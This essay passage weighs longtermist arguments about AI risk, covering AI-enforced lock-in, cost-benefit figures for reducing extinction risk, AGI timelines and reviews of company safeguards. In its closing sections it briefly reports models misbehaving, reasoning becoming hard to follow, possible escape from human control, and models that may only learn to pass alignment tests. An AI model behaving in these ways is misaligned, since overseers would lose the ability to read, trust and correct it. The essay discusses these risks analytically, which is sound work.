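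AI might also make safety long-lasting. Human institutions change as their members die and their successors want different things. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and reload an earlier version to check that their goals haven't changed. Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill and Assadi conclude that an AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely. If that constitution banned building deadly pathogens, the ban could outlast any government. This directly answers Thorstad's doubt that an institution founded today could survive for millions of years.

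One objection is that AI will also speed up the invention of new dangers. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, MacAskill expects advanced AI to bring explosive technological progress, so dangerous technologies and the means of controlling them could arrive almost together. If fifty dangerous inventions are still to come, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity has about a 60% chance of surviving them all, whether they arrive over five centuries or ten years. In the fast case the danger ends within a decade, as the time-of-perils model requires. But people would have far less time to prepare for each invention, so the risks might be much higher than 1%. Faster progress also doesn't bring safety any closer if the dangerous inventions never run out.

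Thorstad doubts the premise of very rapid progress. He has argued elsewhere against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate, partly because good ideas get harder to find. AI could still end the danger if progress were slower, but the dangerous period would last longer.

Rivalry is a harder problem, because nobody can manage the risks for everyone if several countries or companies each control powerful AI systems. A reader of MacAskill's essay objected that those who lock in their values will lose to competitors who can still change. MacAskill could partly reply that defenders supposedly have the advantage in space, so a slow-changing civilisation might still hold its own star system. But the transition would begin on Earth, where defenders have no such advantage against nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. A treaty enforced by AI systems might work better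 than trust between governments, but the rivals would have to agree to it while each still hoped to win.

Even a successful order would itself be a lock-in, because nobody could overturn it. The features that would let it keep risk low for a million centuries would also preserve its mistakes for that long. By the arithmetic of the world government example, it could be worth accepting a future that is 5% worse in exchange for lasting safety, but not one that is close to worthless.

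If AI would end the other dangers to our survival, delaying it would leave us exposed to them for longer. Suppose those dangers add up to 5% per century and would disappear after a successful transition. Every ten years of delay would then lower our chance of survival by about half a percentage point, so a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by more than that, for example from 10% to below 9.5%. Ten years of preparation could plausibly do so, and a delay of a few months would add very little risk from the other dangers.

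Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without stopping research. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought this was worth considering, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

### What a small cut in AI risk is worth

Suppose an action cuts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%. A little over eight billion people are alive today, so if extinction would happen while most of them are still living, the action saves about 800,000 of them in expectation.

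The number of future people saved by reducing AI risk now depends on what happens after this century. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption of ten billion lives per century and includes only people in later centuries.

| Risk after this century | Expected later centuries | Future lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 | 4 million |
| 1% in every century | 99 | about 100 million |
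| 20% for nine more centuries, then 0.01% | about 1,350 | about 1.3 billion |
| 0.01% in every century | 9,999 | about 10 billion |
| One in a million in every century | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

If risk stays at 20%, counting future people makes reducing AI risk now about six times as valuable as it is for present people alone. If risk falls to one in a million, counting them makes it more than a million times as valuable.

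The uniform prior removes most of this difference, because the longer a safe future is, the less likely it is that its decisive century is now. A one in ten thousand chance of 10 billion lives and a one in a million chance of a trillion lives both have an expected value of a million lives. A sceptic who expects a constant 20% risk, and gives a safe future no more credence than the uniform prior allows, would therefore count about five million future lives. A Bayes factor of 100 in favour of a safe future would add about 100 million more.

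At $4,000 per life, the cost of saving someone with bednets, saving 800,000 present lives justifies spending up to about $3.2 billion. Adding the sceptic's five million future lives raises the limit to about $23 billion. If risk falls to 0.01%, the limit is $40 trillion, roughly a third of what the world produces in a year. An action that costs a billion dollars is well within all three limits, so anyone who could find one wouldn't need to settle the dispute about the hinge of history. The dispute matters for actions that are far more expensive or far less certain to work.

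### The case from present people

Governments pay much more than $4,000 to save a life. American agencies commonly approve safety measures that cost up to about $10 million for each death they prevent. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this ordinary cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes and argue that the United States should spend about $400 billion over a decade on measures that would cut the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. With about 340 million Americans at risk, that is around $1.2 million for each American life saved, without counting lives abroad or in the future.

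On the same basis, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 34,000 American lives in expectation and is worth up to $340 billion to the United States. This estimate doesn't depend on how long the future will be or on whether our century is special. Ordinary voters could also accept it, which is part of Shulman and Thornley's point. They would probably refuse to spend most of their country's income on people in the far future.

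Benefits to people alive today can't justify everything longtermists want, however. For example, a shelter could let a thousand people survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If there is a 1% chance that anyone will need it, it saves ten present lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that benefit is worth only $100 million, even though the shelter might preserve the entire human future. Shulman and Thornley accept that the case for such shelters depends largely on concern for future generations.

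The argument that reducing AI risk protects people alive today is also weaker for lock-in. An AI system that took control without violence, or a government that used AI to stay in power forever, might leave most of these people no worse off. If so, protecting them would add almost nothing to the case for preventing lock-in.

Counting only people alive today could even favour building advanced AI quickly. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to nearly 60 million more deaths, so it would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives on average. For someone who also counts a million future centuries, those deaths are few compared with the lives at stake, and a far smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. Work on AI safety is worth funding under both approaches,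 but they can lead to different conclusions about how fast to build AI.

### Acting now or saving for later

A philanthropist can also invest the money for later, which the 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* calls "buck-passing". MacAskill's later chapter estimates the benefit by comparing the money's growth with the economy's, because a fixed sum buys less influence in a richer world. If investments grow one percentage point a year faster than the economy, the money's share of the economy is seven times as large after 200 years. This is a more careful estimate of the benefit than the 17,000-fold growth of the money itself over 200 years at 5% a year.

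Later people may also know more. MacAskill imagines that we have a 60% chance of making the right decision about how to spend our resources, and someone in the future would have an 80% chance. If the right decision is worth 1 unit and the wrong one nothing, we should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to pass the resources on.

In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 post, Shulman argued that waiting may be worse than it looks, partly because later populations are likely to be larger, so each person will have a smaller share of the influence. MacAskill makes a similar point about the past in the post. The seventeenth century had only about a fifth as many people as the twentieth, so an altruist living then could have had more direct impact, even if the twentieth century mattered more overall.

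Shulman's other reason is that an earlier lock-in may leave later people unable to change the outcome. If each century has a 10% chance of a lock-in, the chance of getting through ten centuries without one is about 35%, so money saved for a decisive moment a thousand years away would usually arrive too late.

A simple comparison combines both points. Suppose a donation to AI safety does 1 unit of good if the transition to advanced AI is near, and none otherwise. If people save the money instead, a lock-in makes it useless if the transition is near, but otherwise it grows sevenfold as a share of the economy over two centuries. With a one in three chance that the transition is near, saving is better only if a given share of the economy would do more than a fourteenth as much good later as it would now with a transition near. With a 0.1% chance, that threshold falls to about one seven-thousandth.

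MacAskill's estimates have moved a long way between those two cases. In 2019, he put the chance that we live at the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (a very rapid increase in AI capabilities) starts within ten years at more than one in three. The two estimates are of different things, because an intelligence explosion might not settle the whole future. But the later estimate makes saving for two centuries much less attractive.

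Even a low chance that our time is pivotal can justify acting now. One commenter on the 2019 post argued that a 1% chance of living at the decisive time might warrant full effort if the chance won't be as high again for a very long time. Suppose the chance is 1% now and will be 0.1% in two centuries. Money saved until then would be seven times as large a share of the economy, but only a tenth as likely to be available at the decisive time, so spending it now would be better.

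If the transition is about ten years away, money saved now has little time to grow. With the same one-point advantage over economic growth, ten years of saving would increase its size relative to the economy by only about a tenth. A short wait could still make sense if there were more money than good projects, or if the next year's research would show which projects work. Spending now can also be a form of investment, since training AI safety researchers this year could produce results well within the decade.

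MacAskill's experience also counts in favour of early work. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled attending seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and said he had since seen how influential the early foundational work on misaligned AI had been. People did that work when few others were interested, a decade before AI became a large industry.

### Is the transition near?

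The people building AI give some of the shortest forecasts. In September 2026, Legg still put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, meaning artificial general intelligence that can do roughly the mental tasks an ordinary person can. AGI has no agreed definition, and Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis uses a more demanding one that requires the full range of human mental abilities. Even so, he expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

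Outside experts expect AGI later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) in April and May. It defined AGI as a system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a top professional, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Without that assumption, the figures suggest roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

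Experts and superforecasters in the survey also estimated how AI will compare with earlier technologies by 2040. Experts gave an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of human beings and a 24% chance that it will rank with inventions like agriculture. Superforecasters gave 8.5% and 23%. A change as large as the rise of humans might not lock anything in, but if it had even a 1% chance of doing so, the experts' estimate would imply about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lock-in by 2040. That is a thousand times the one-in-a-million chance that a uniform prior assigns to each century in a history of a million centuries.

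These forecasts may be too cautious. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what the leaders predicted for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen months. If the same held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, though nobody has tested the rule on a prediction like that.

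There are also signs that AI is starting to speed up AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined non-public evidence from Anthropic about the models the company had in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

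In the 2019 post, MacAskill gave little weight to arguments that the present is special because they rested on informal reasoning instead of data or well-understood mechanisms. He also noted that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technologies, from trains and bicycles to nuclear power. There are now measured trends in what AI can do, and forecasters have mostly underestimated its progress. This evidence addresses his objection about data better than his point about exaggerated dangers, because people can be right that a technology will transform the world and still be wrong that it threatens to end it, as many were about nuclear power.

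### Can anyone influence it?

A near transition makes our time more likely to be pivotal. For our time to be influential in MacAskill's sense, people also have to know what to do, and the evidence on whether they do is much less clear.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their makers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

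If the risk from AI is low now because models have limited abilities, it will probably rise as the models improve, unless safeguards improve too. In that case, there is still useful work to do on safeguards, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that present methods will work on stronger systems.

Companies can change course when they see a problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. In an essay that 凤凰网 summarised, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind warned of a decline in how well people can follow the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought developers could keep reasoning readable by designing for it from the start, but that competition weakens the incentive to do so and that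 regulation might help. Choices like these require little sacrifice compared with what is at stake, and companies are making them now.

It is much harder to say how much any of this reduces the risk. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models do on tests of alignment, but training may have taught the models only to pass the tests. Nobody can show that a particular project will cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. If the true reduction is a hundred times smaller, the project saves 8,000 present lives in expectation instead of 800,000, and every estimate of the future lives it saves also falls by a factor of a hundred.
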